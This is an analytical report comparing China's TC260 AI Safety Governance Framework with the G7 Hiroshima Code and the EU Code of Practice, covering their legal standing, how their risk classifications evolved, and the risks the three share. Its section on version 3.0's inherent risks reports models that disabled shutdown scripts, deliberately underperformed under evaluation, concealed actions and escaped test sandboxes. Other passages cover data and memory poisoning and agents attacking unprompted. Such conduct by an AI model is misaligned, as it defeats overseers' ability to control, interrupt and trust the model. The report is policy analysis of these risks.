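# China's AI Safety Governance Framework compared with the G7 Hiroshima Code and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

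## The documents compared and their legal standing

China, the G7 and the European Union (EU) have each published a text on how developers of advanced AI should handle its risks. The Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee known as TC260 has issued a new version of it every September since 2024. The G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, adopted its International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems in October 2023. The document is usually called the Hiroshima Code, after the summit where the talks behind it began under Japan's presidency of the group. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) in July 2025.

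None of these texts is a law, and a developer can decline all of them, but the consequences of declining differ considerably. The EU Code is an optional way to meet legal duties that the AI Act imposes anyway. China's TC260 framework imposes no duties, but the agency that guides its drafting also writes and enforces binding AI rules there. The Hiroshima Code has no regulator behind it.

### A Chinese framework without legal force of its own

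National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes technical standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It published version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The current text, version 3.0, was published on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. According to 新华网 (Xinhua), in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technical support centre, research institutes and companies. A similar group was involved in version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that the acknowledgements in that version list Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities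 and the technical institutes that advise the government.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is about 130 pages long, with the Chinese original followed by an official English translation. It sorts risks into inherent risks from the technology itself, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society, and matches them with countermeasures. It then gives separate guidelines for developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. Some measures are for the government, such as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try out new products under supervision and with some room for error.

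The commentators agree that the framework is not legally binding. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview for compliance lawyers, classed version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law nor a national standard, and Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 non-binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 in the same way to China Central Television. In English excerpts from that interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen also calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. In the fuller Chinese transcript, reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler that a supervisor can hold up against a company. This is one scholar's expectation, not a statement of CAC policy. Still, although a developer breaks no rule by ignoring the framework,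 an inspector may later measure its product against it.

The guidance can also gain force more slowly, through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that by October some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were final and in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on categorising and grading risks, an idea introduced in that version. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also non-regulatory guidance, and expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. The labelling standards support this expectation, but control of online content was already at the centre of Chinese AI regulation,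 so guidance on other risks, such as loss of control, may not become binding as quickly.

Chinese companies and laboratories have also issued voluntary texts on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In December 2024, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others signed industry commitments, which the policy database AGORA summarises in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework).

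### What the word anquan covers

The Chinese title of the TC260 framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety or security, and only the context shows which. Sheehan and Singer note that the official translation of version 2.0 uses "safety" throughout, although the Chinese term covers extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. A year earlier, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) used "safety" in its title but called for "equal emphasis on development and security" in its opening principles.

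The word anquan covers a wide range of risks. Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework lists among its inherent anquan risks that a model may deceive its evaluators or refuse a user's instructions, which any Western AI safety researcher would recognise. The same class includes the danger that "certain countries" cut off supplies of chips and software through export controls, which few English speakers would consider an AI safety risk. A shared heading in a Chinese and a European text is therefore weak evidence of a shared concern, and a comparison has to examine the individual risks.

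### The Hiroshima Code and its questionnaire

G7 leaders published the Hiroshima Code on 30 October 2023. It addresses organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models and generative AI, but sets no numerical threshold for "advanced". In the code's eleven actions, the G7 asks these organisations to identify and reduce risks before release, watch for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information on incidents, adopt and disclose risk management policies, and invest in security. It also asks them to work on ways to mark AI-generated content and to protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use. The remaining actions ask them to prioritise safety research, the use of AI for problems such as climate change and health, and international technical standards.

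An organisation that ignores the Hiroshima Code breaches no obligation, and nobody can penalise it. The Code relies on publicity instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the Code. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The wording of the Code itself has not changed since 2023.

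More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form when the OECD (2026) announced it. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, but none of China's large model developers. The list is broad because version 2.0 is meant to draw in small and medium enterprises. As a result, a completed report indicates very little about whether an organisation builds frontier models.

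### The EU Code and the statute behind it

The AI Act regulates AI systems, the finished products, according to their use and its risks, and general-purpose AI models according to their capability. The EU Code belongs to the part on models. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rough test, under which a model normally counts if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic).

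A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that others build on it. Because high-impact capabilities cannot be observed directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's mark for general-purpose models. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the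 threshold.

Independent experts drafted the EU Code in a process organised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third and by far the longest, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Code therefore has a much narrower audience than the TC260 framework, which includes guidelines for ordinary chatbot users and covers risks from robots.

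Providers can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by some other adequate means, and the Commission can fine it if it fails. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and its models remained subject to the Act. For a developer deciding whether to ignore the Code, this continuing obligation is the main contrast with the other two documents.

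The Act's timetable changed in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from mid-June, reports that Parliament voted for a package of simplifications and a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval by the end of the month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*, a report on the Slovenian news site Siol. It delays some requirements and reduces the burden on smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026). The delay applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, whose rules now start in December 2027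 or August 2028 depending on the type. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore states that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Providers have had to meet the rules since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the whole reform cosmetic, arguing that it gives Brussels more time but does not fix the overregulation of high-risk systems. The EU Code does not rest on the part of the Act she criticises.

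| Document | Issuer | First issued | Addressees | Legal force | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | TC260, guided by the CAC | September 2024 | Developers, deployers, operators and users of AI, and government bodies | None of its own; possible benchmark for regulators and source of later standards | 3.0 (September 2026) |
| Hiroshima Code | G7 | October 2023 | Organisations developing advanced AI systems | None; voluntary public reporting through the OECD | Text of 2023; reporting framework 2.0 (May 2026) |
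| EU Code | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models; one chapter only for models with systemic risk | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with binding duties | Text of July 2025 |
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | July 2024 | Among others, providers of general-purpose AI models | Binding | As amended in 2026 |

### Diplomacy abroad or a roadmap at home

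The intended audiences of the G7 and EU codes are clear, but analysts disagree about whom TC260 wrote its framework for. The answer affects how much readers can infer from the framework's wording. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, the framework is part of China's AI diplomacy, and its similarities to Western texts may be meant to impress them. If it wrote mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, the framework is more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think about the risks and to indicate what developers will have to do.

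Good evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 said version 1.0 was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced in October 2023, and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. The initiative, published by China's Foreign Ministry as *全球人工智能治理倡议*, calls on states to exchange information and to form a governance framework and standards with broad consensus. Every version of the framework has come with an official English translation for foreign readers. When version 2.0 appeared, the CAC said it would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, in a statement that Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An expert whom China Daily interviewed at the time praised version 2.0 for aligning further with international norms.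 Foreign readers also look for diplomatic signals in the framework. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, headed its brief on version 3.0 with what the framework "tells us before Xi meets Trump".

Sheehan and Singer, writing about version 2.0 in October 2025, weighed part of this evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Their main reason is that the first framework led to Chinese standards within months. They also note that TC260 released version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the UN, China instead presented a rather vague initiative on cooperation in applying AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not prepare for any specific international agreement.

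The first of these reasons is stronger. A domestic launch proves little, because a government can present a text to its own industry and give diplomats the translation the next day. Standards take work to produce, and companies have to follow some of them. But a record of standards shows only that the framework has a domestic use, and it may have a foreign one too. SESEC, the office of Europe's standardisation expert in China, saw both uses from the start. Its *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes version 1.0 as well suited to international adoption and predicts that new Chinese standards will follow it.

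Most of version 3.0 fits the domestic reading. TC260 again chose Cybersecurity Week for the launch, this time in Jinan. The preface no longer gives the Global AI Governance Initiative as the purpose and instead cites new trends in the technology, new governance challenges and a practical consensus on preventing risks. The guidelines and appendices, which include a new framework for managing the risks of AI agents, fill more than twenty of the 48 pages in Chinese, while the section on deepening consensus takes up about one. TC260 is also planning standards for agents. Its 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, which also describes a report proposing eight new standards in the field, six of them for the next one to two years.

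The officials and experts who presented version 3.0 on state television also spoke mostly about domestic matters. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre names gaps in compliance testing, including contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Tang Ning of an industry alliance wants users and security firms to work together on group, industry and national standards. But Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies presents the framework as a practical reference for global governance and stresses helping the Global South build AI capacity.

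TC260's wording on international cooperation, however, has become more specific. In version 1.0 it favoured sharing best practices and "establishing open platforms", but named no platform. In the corresponding principle of version 3.0 it names the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and calls for closer alignment of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The aim is the early formation of a global governance framework with broad consensus, a phrase taken almost unchanged from the 2023 initiative missing from the preface. TC260 also wants work on consensus norms for catastrophic AI risks. China had launched WAICO in Shanghai two months before version 3.0, as an intergovernmental body outside the UN with 29 founding members. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names eight of them, including Russia,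 Indonesia and Brazil, and none of the eight is a member of the G7 or the EU.

Sheehan and Singer's view of the main audience therefore holds for version 3.0, but their remark about international agreements needs amending. TC260 now names a forum where it would like rules and standards to converge, though the principle doesn't specify any agreement for the forum to reach. The forum is China's own, and the governments behind the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code would have to join it or deal with it from outside.

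## How China's framework classifies risks, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The TC260 framework sorts risks by where they come from, not by how serious they are. A flaw in a model falls into one class, a criminal's use of the model into another, and the model's effect on the job market into a third. TC260 proposes countermeasures for each class. According to the preface to version 3.0, the framework keeps the same core sequence of classifying risks, responding with technology and then adding governance. The risks themselves have changed considerably since 2024.

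### Two classes in version 1.0

TC260 began with two classes of 13 risks each, one of which covers inherent risks. Six of the inherent risks concern models and algorithms. Nobody can fully explain how models reach their outputs, and they may discriminate, perform badly in unfamiliar conditions or present invented statements as fact. Attackers can steal or alter them, or mislead them with specially crafted inputs. Four more risks concern data: unlawful collection, harmful or poisoned training data, careless labelling of training examples, and leaks. The other three concern what TC260 calls AI systems, meaning the development tools, the computing infrastructure and the supply of chips and software.

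TC260 put the application risks into four groups according to where the harm appears:

- **Cyberspace:** harmful or false content, including content that threatens "ideological security"; people who cannot tell whether they are dealing with an AI; employees who type confidential data into a chatbot; cyberattacks; and flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it.
- **The real world:** failures in sectors such as finance, energy and transport; help with ordinary crime; and help for non-experts who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.
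- **Cognition:** "information cocoons", in which personalised services show people more and more of what they already like; and cognitive warfare, the use of fake news and bots to sway opinion and interfere in other countries.
- **Ethics:** discrimination, disruption of the traditional social order, and AI that becomes uncontrollable.

The ethics group fits badly into a class about use. TC260 describes in its last entry an AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. That danger comes from the AI's own conduct, whatever its users intended. Disruption of the social order can also happen without misuse, when millions of people use AI as its makers intended. By version 3.0, TC260 had created a separate class for such effects.

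### From a risk to a countermeasure

For each risk, TC260 first sets out technical countermeasures for developers, service providers and users, then governance measures that also involve government bodies, industry associations and others. A table at the end of version 1.0 links the risks to both kinds of measures. The rows below condense six of its entries.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Technical countermeasures | Governance measures |
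|---|---|---|
| Poor explainability | Make systems easier to explain and predict | Research on explainability; a responsible system of research, development and application |
| Harmful or poisoned training data | Five measures, on data quality, intellectual property, weapons data, sensitive data and cross-border rules | Better regulations on data security and personal information |
| Disrupted supply of chips and software | Consider supply-chain security; track and repair flaws in hardware and software | More diverse sources and joint development; information sharing and emergency response |
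| Use of AI for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering | The same five measures as for every application risk, including tiered management and traceability |
| Misuse for weapons of mass destruction | Keep services within a preset scope; trace how customers finally use them | As above |
| AI beyond human control | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | As above |

Data poisoning illustrates the chain. An attacker plants altered examples in a model's training data. According to TC260, this interferes with the model's probability distribution (roughly, how likely it is to produce each possible output) and makes it less accurate and reliable. Version 1.0 puts poisoning in the same entry as training data that is false, biased or in breach of intellectual property rights, so the table lists five countermeasures for that entry.

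Only one of the five measures has much to do with poisoning. In it, TC260 asks developers to use truthful, diverse data from legitimate sources and to promptly filter out wrong or biased material. Under the other four, developers should respect intellectual property, keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training set, follow data protection standards, and obey rules on cross-border data and exports. A developer could follow all five and still train on a sabotaged dataset. The governance step for all four data risks is broader still, consisting of clearer regulations on data security and personal information, from training through to output.

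The most useful advice on poisoning is in the safety guidelines, which the table doesn't mention. In them, TC260 tells developers to make sure data sources are clear, secure the training environment, and improve how they sample and test training data. It also wants commercial products to be able to revert to an earlier version, so a developer who discovers poisoning late could return to a clean one.

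Some other pairings of risks and countermeasures are weaker. A mechanism that keeps outsiders from tampering with a model does little for the victims if a paying customer uses the model to write malicious code. The table's only countermeasures for uncontrollable AI are emergency controls for systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public health and safety. These might limit the damage in a hospital or a power grid, but they would not stop a laboratory from training a model that escapes control. The countermeasures against weapons of mass destruction fit better, because limits on a service and checks on its end use both make misuse harder. The pairing in version 1.0 works as an index to the document, but a company would still have to work out for itself how to contain most of these risks.

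TC260 kept the same order in version 3.0. Its chapter on technical countermeasures has one part for each class of risk, and a chapter on governance follows. 央广网's report on the launch calls technology and management the framework's "two legs". The technical measures include safety testing, content recognition and traceability, while the management measures consist of clear responsibilities, internal rules and emergency procedures. The technical measures against data poisoning are not yet complete. Two years after TC260 first listed the risk, Wang Zhiwei said on state television that the gaps included a lack of routine testing for contaminated training data.

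### Effects on society in version 2.0

In 2025 TC260 added the third class, derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives as the main examples job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, and ethical concerns, including the amplification of bias and threats to education and innovation. If a company replaces its translators with a system that works perfectly, it has not misused the technology, but the translators still lose their jobs. The two older classes did not properly cover this kind of harm.

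In version 2.0, TC260's concern about work also shifted to job losses. In version 1.0, it had warned, in a single entry on the social order, that AI might transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Version 1.0 had no entry on energy use, and the closest risk it listed was attackers wasting a system's computing resources.

A second addition concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer name abuse of open-source models, together with loss of control, as the growing concerns in version 2.0. In version 1.0, TC260 had recommended open-source release as a way to strengthen the supply chain and had listed no risk specific to open models. The closest entry covered flaws that pass from any foundation model to the products built on it. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping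 human control* (2026), Chinese companies promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defensive work.

The framework already covered weapons knowledge before 2025. Version 1.0 listed it as a risk and included countermeasures both before training and after release.

In version 2.0, TC260 also introduced five levels of severity, so a risk now has a grade as well as a class. It reorganised the safety guidelines to follow an AI system through its life cycle, replacing version 1.0's separate lists for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. SESEC expects the new arrangement to leave fewer gaps and to match more closely how companies build products.

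Wen Yuheng, the law scholar whom China Daily quoted on version 3.0, sees the yearly versions as an attempt to keep up with fast-moving technology, and credits version 2.0 with adding fundamental principles for trustworthy AI and the new class of risks. The expert who praised version 2.0 in China Daily a year earlier presented the idea of trustworthy AI as a response to an international consensus. These explanations are compatible, since new products can prompt a revision and foreign texts can supply some of its vocabulary.

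### Inherent risks in version 3.0

TC260 now gives a reason for each of the three classes. Inherent risks are the technical defects and weak points that AI has as a product of information technology. Application risks arise because AI is also a tool, which people may misuse by mistake or on purpose. Derivative risks arise because AI is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control.

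The inherent class has 17 entries under four headings, covering models, algorithms, data, and computing facilities with their runtime environment. Models and algorithms shared a heading in version 1.0. The algorithm heading in version 3.0 keeps three of the old entries, on poor explainability, bias and weak robustness. The model heading covers invented output, unreliable safety mechanisms, unexpected behaviour, and injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a model's input to get past its safeguards.

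The entry on safety mechanisms criticises both closed and open models. A company that keeps its model closed designs the safety mechanism alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy already in circulation. Most Western discussion of model safety focuses on these problems with open models. TC260's criticism of closed models matches the case Chinese developers make for open weights, though TC260 does not conclude that open models are safer.

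The entry on unexpected behaviour is the largest change from version 1.0 in this class. To complete a task, TC260 warns, a model may break rules, obtain system privileges and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
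- Others recognised that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
- In a third group of cases, models that were trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and entered real external systems.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust. Doubt about test results affects the rest of the framework, since many of its countermeasures depend on testing. The box does not name the models or companies, so readers cannot trace the individual cases from it.

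Data is the longest of the four headings, with seven entries. Poisoning now has its own entry, and TC260 has extended it beyond training to include tampering with knowledge bases, web sources and the stored memory of an AI agent. Many AI products look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can alter those documents without touching the model. A company that checks only its training data would therefore miss part of this risk.

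Several other data entries have no direct predecessor in version 1.0. One covers developers who keep no record of their training data or don't ensure that its sources are lawful. Another covers false or incomplete statements about individuals, which European data protection law also addresses. A third covers synthetic data, which AI generates for use in training. If developers mix it in without checks, the model can diverge from reality, lose rare cases and amplify existing errors, until its performance declines. Outsiders may also be able to infer the sensitive original data from the synthetic data.

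Under the computing heading, TC260 lists defects in chips and computing networks, which could let attackers steal a model's parameters or hijack its training. It also lists flawed software components, including the plug-ins and "skills" that agents use. The remaining entry is about the supply chain.

### Export controls as a safety risk

The supply-chain entry in version 3.0 covers foreign export controls. TC260 accuses the countries that impose them of exploiting technological monopolies to create barriers to development, and of maliciously cutting the supply chain. The list of supplies at risk now includes services as well as chips, software and tools, but the entry has otherwise hardly changed since version 1.0. TC260 doesn't name a country, but the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022.

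Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the EU Code has an entry comparable to the one on export controls. Western texts also deal with supply chains, but they usually mean compromised components, such as a software library with a hidden backdoor, which TC260 covers separately. The export-control entry concerns potential harm to companies that want to build AI, rather than harm caused by AI. The breadth of *anquan* explains why the entry is in the framework, but not why it counts as an inherent risk. TC260 defines that class by technical defects and weak points, and a US government decision to restrict exports doesn't fit that definition.

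The countermeasures in version 1.0 have the same split. For the technical measures, TC260 asks organisations to consider supply chain security and to repair flaws in hardware and software. These are sound practices, but they don't help against an embargo. The governance measures address an embargo more directly. They include open-source release, joint development of chips, frameworks and software, and a wider range of suppliers. These measures are in effect industrial policy, and a developer can contribute to them only in part. Elsewhere in the document, TC260 tells developers who provide models or algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements. It therefore objects to the controls that other countries impose on China, not to export controls in general.

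Supply chains remain a priority in version 3.0. Wen told China Daily that the new text calls for stronger management of supply-chain safety and the open-source ecosystem.

### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

The application class takes up roughly half the pages on risks in version 3.0. Its first three headings, AI agents, embodied AI and the impact on cybersecurity, were not in version 1.0.

Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with the help of software tools. TC260 divides their risks according to how an agent works:

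- **Identity and permissions:** an attacker may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or its owner may give it too much authority.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent may misunderstand what the user wants or stray from the task, and an attacker may replace its goal.
- **Use of tools:** someone may hijack or poison a tool, or contaminate the data that it returns.
- **Memory:** the agent may store things it should not keep or remember them wrongly, and outsiders may contaminate or steal what it has stored.

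TC260 also lists four risks for embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle. Sensors can fail because of interference, false signals or a sudden change in light. A wrong decision can injure a patient during surgery or stop a production line. Robots that resemble people can confuse users about what they are dealing with, make them emotionally dependent or leave them open to manipulation, and it may be unclear who is liable after an accident. Finally, when machines work in groups, such as in warehouses or unmanned fleets, one machine's failure can spread to the others.

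TC260's assessment of cybersecurity risks has changed considerably. In version 1.0, cyberattacks were one of five entries on cyberspace, and the concern was that AI would make attackers more efficient. Version 3.0 has three entries. The first is that people can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and may even build autonomous cyberweapons. The second is that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples may fail altogether. The third is that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of capabilities in cyberspace, which resembles the complaint about export controls, since both concern countries with less access to the best technology.

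The third entry describes an attack with no human attacker. An agent with a legitimate task may violate the rules, form the intention to attack by itself and break into other systems. In another box, TC260 explains that developers give agents access to networks, files and program execution. If the limits on the model, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring are all inadequate, an error in reasoning can lead directly to a real action. TC260 also reports there that advanced models have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks and broken through the restrictions of test environments.

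This entry overlaps with the one on unexpected behaviour in the inherent class. A model that breaks out of a test and enters an outside system belongs under both, and the framework has separate countermeasures for the two classes. The duplication makes practical sense because the company that trains a model can make it less likely to break rules, and the company that deploys it decides which networks and files it can reach.

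TC260 gives its reasons for these headings in the preface. Models have become better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, and agents have spread from specialist uses to personal assistants and phones. AI has gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so risks that used to stay in cyberspace can reach the physical world. Wen makes the same point to China Daily and calls the focus on agents and embodied AI a structural shift in governance.

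The new element in version 3.0 is AI that acts with little supervision, which has changed entries throughout the classification. 央广网 instead describes a move from individual technical steps to the whole process, including data, algorithms, models, applications and supply chains. That overstates the change, because version 1.0 already covered all of those subjects, and in it TC260 wrote that risks exist at every stage from design to maintenance.

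### Derivative risks and self-improving AI

The derivative class is the shortest in version 3.0, taking up about two of the roughly eleven pages on risks in the Chinese text. English readers may miss the connection between these risks and their countermeasures, because the official English contents list uses "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in the other. The Chinese text uses *yansheng* (衍生) in both.

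Version 1.0 listed loss of control last among the ethical risks, which were part of the application class. It fits better in its current place among the derivative risks, since it need not result from anyone's misuse. TC260 now covers it in other parts of the framework too. The inherent risks include models that resist shutdown, and the application risks include agents that attack on their own initiative. Version 1.0 had four general principles, and version 3.0 has a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. This principle requires that AI always remain under human control, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure this.

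In the preface, TC260 adds that models already show signs of optimising their own learning and of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. It asks whether the speed and direction of AI development could go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The Straits Times reported on the day of the launch that warnings by researchers at the US developer Anthropic about models escaping human control had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

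TC260 writes cautiously about self-improvement and asks only for attention and vigilance in the preface, but its view of the subject has become more concrete since 2024. Version 1.0 explicitly described uncontrollable AI as a future risk, and the entry included self-awareness, which is hard to establish by testing. The corresponding passages in version 3.0 cover refused shutdowns, concealed abilities and escapes from test environments, all of which a developer can look for before releasing a model.

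## Which risks the Chinese, G7 and EU texts share

The TC260 framework, the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. All three also mention discrimination, privacy and false content. But their entries on these risks differ in who might cause the harm, what the harm would be and when a developer should act. Other risks appear in only one or two of the texts.

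### The lists side by side

The G7's list is in the first of the Hiroshima Code's eleven actions, on identifying and reducing risks before and after release. Organisations should pay attention to seven items when they design their tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
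- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a single event that starts a chain reaction affecting a whole city, community or field of activity.

The G7 added the words "as appropriate", so an organisation can decide that an item does not apply to its system.

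The EU Code lists risks in two tiers. Every signatory whose model is classed as having systemic risk must assess the four risks in the first tier: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large groups or important decision-makers believe and do. The second tier is a wider list in an appendix, based on the types of harm in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Its examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, the concentration of power, and risks to mental health, the environment and economic security. Signatories must consider these too, but they fully assess only those they find to be systemic for their model.

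TC260 has the longest list because its three classes cover almost anything that could go wrong with AI. In the table, "in detail" means the text describes how the harm would come about, and "briefly" means it only names the risk. The Hiroshima column covers only the first action. The TC260 column refers to version 3.0 unless it gives an earlier version.

| Risk | Hiroshima Code | EU Code | TC260 framework |
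|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | In detail | In detail | In detail (2.0) |
| Cyber offence | In detail | In detail | In detail |
| Loss of control | Briefly, as self-replication and training of other models | In detail | In detail |
| Manipulation of opinion | Briefly, as disinformation | In detail | In detail (1.0) |
| Illegal or false content | Briefly | Briefly | In detail (1.0) |
| Bias and discrimination | Briefly | Briefly | In detail |
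| Privacy and personal data | Briefly | Briefly | In detail |
| Physical accidents and critical infrastructure | In detail | Briefly | In detail |
| Failures that spread from one system to others | In detail | Briefly | In detail |
| Invented or unreliable output | Absent | Briefly, as a source of other risks | In detail |
| Work and the economy | Absent | Briefly, as economic security | In detail (2.0) |
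| Environment and energy | Absent | Briefly | In detail (2.0) |
| Supplies cut off by foreign export controls | Absent | Absent | In detail |

The TC260 column reflects the framework's breadth more than special concern about each risk. The framework addresses everyone from chip suppliers to chatbot users, which gave TC260 reason to explain invented output and careless data labelling. The EU Code's safety chapter addresses a handful of companies and could leave ordinary product failures to other laws.

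Leading developers outside China also concentrate on the risks in the first three rows. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies for their most capable models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42, but none is Chinese. When METR first compared such policies in 2024, all of them used capability thresholds, which covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The Hiroshima Code's items on weapons, hacking and self-replication closely resemble this list.

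### CBRN weapons: terrorists, barriers and training data

The three texts are most alike on the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The G7 is concerned that advanced AI lowers the barriers to developing, designing, acquiring or using these weapons, "including for non-state actors". The EU Code uses very similar wording about barriers but refers to malicious actors in general. It also covers accidents, as well as attackers who could have carried out an attack without AI but would do more damage with it.

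TC260 is more specific about who might misuse AI. Version 2.0 of its framework, which China Daily quoted in English, names "extremists or terrorists" who might acquire the know-how to design, produce and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, whereas version 1.0 referred to non-experts. TC260 also warns of harm beyond an attack itself, since such misuse would undermine existing control regimes and threaten peace in every region. This is the language of arms control treaties, and nothing similar appears in the corresponding G7 and EU entries.

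The texts differ most on when a developer should act. TC260 traces the danger to training data. It explains in version 2.0 that models learn from broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and that some can also look up documents before they answer. This reasoning fits the countermeasures in version 1.0, which begin with the training data. The G7 and EU drafters start from what a finished model could help an attacker do, which a developer finds out by testing the model before and after release.

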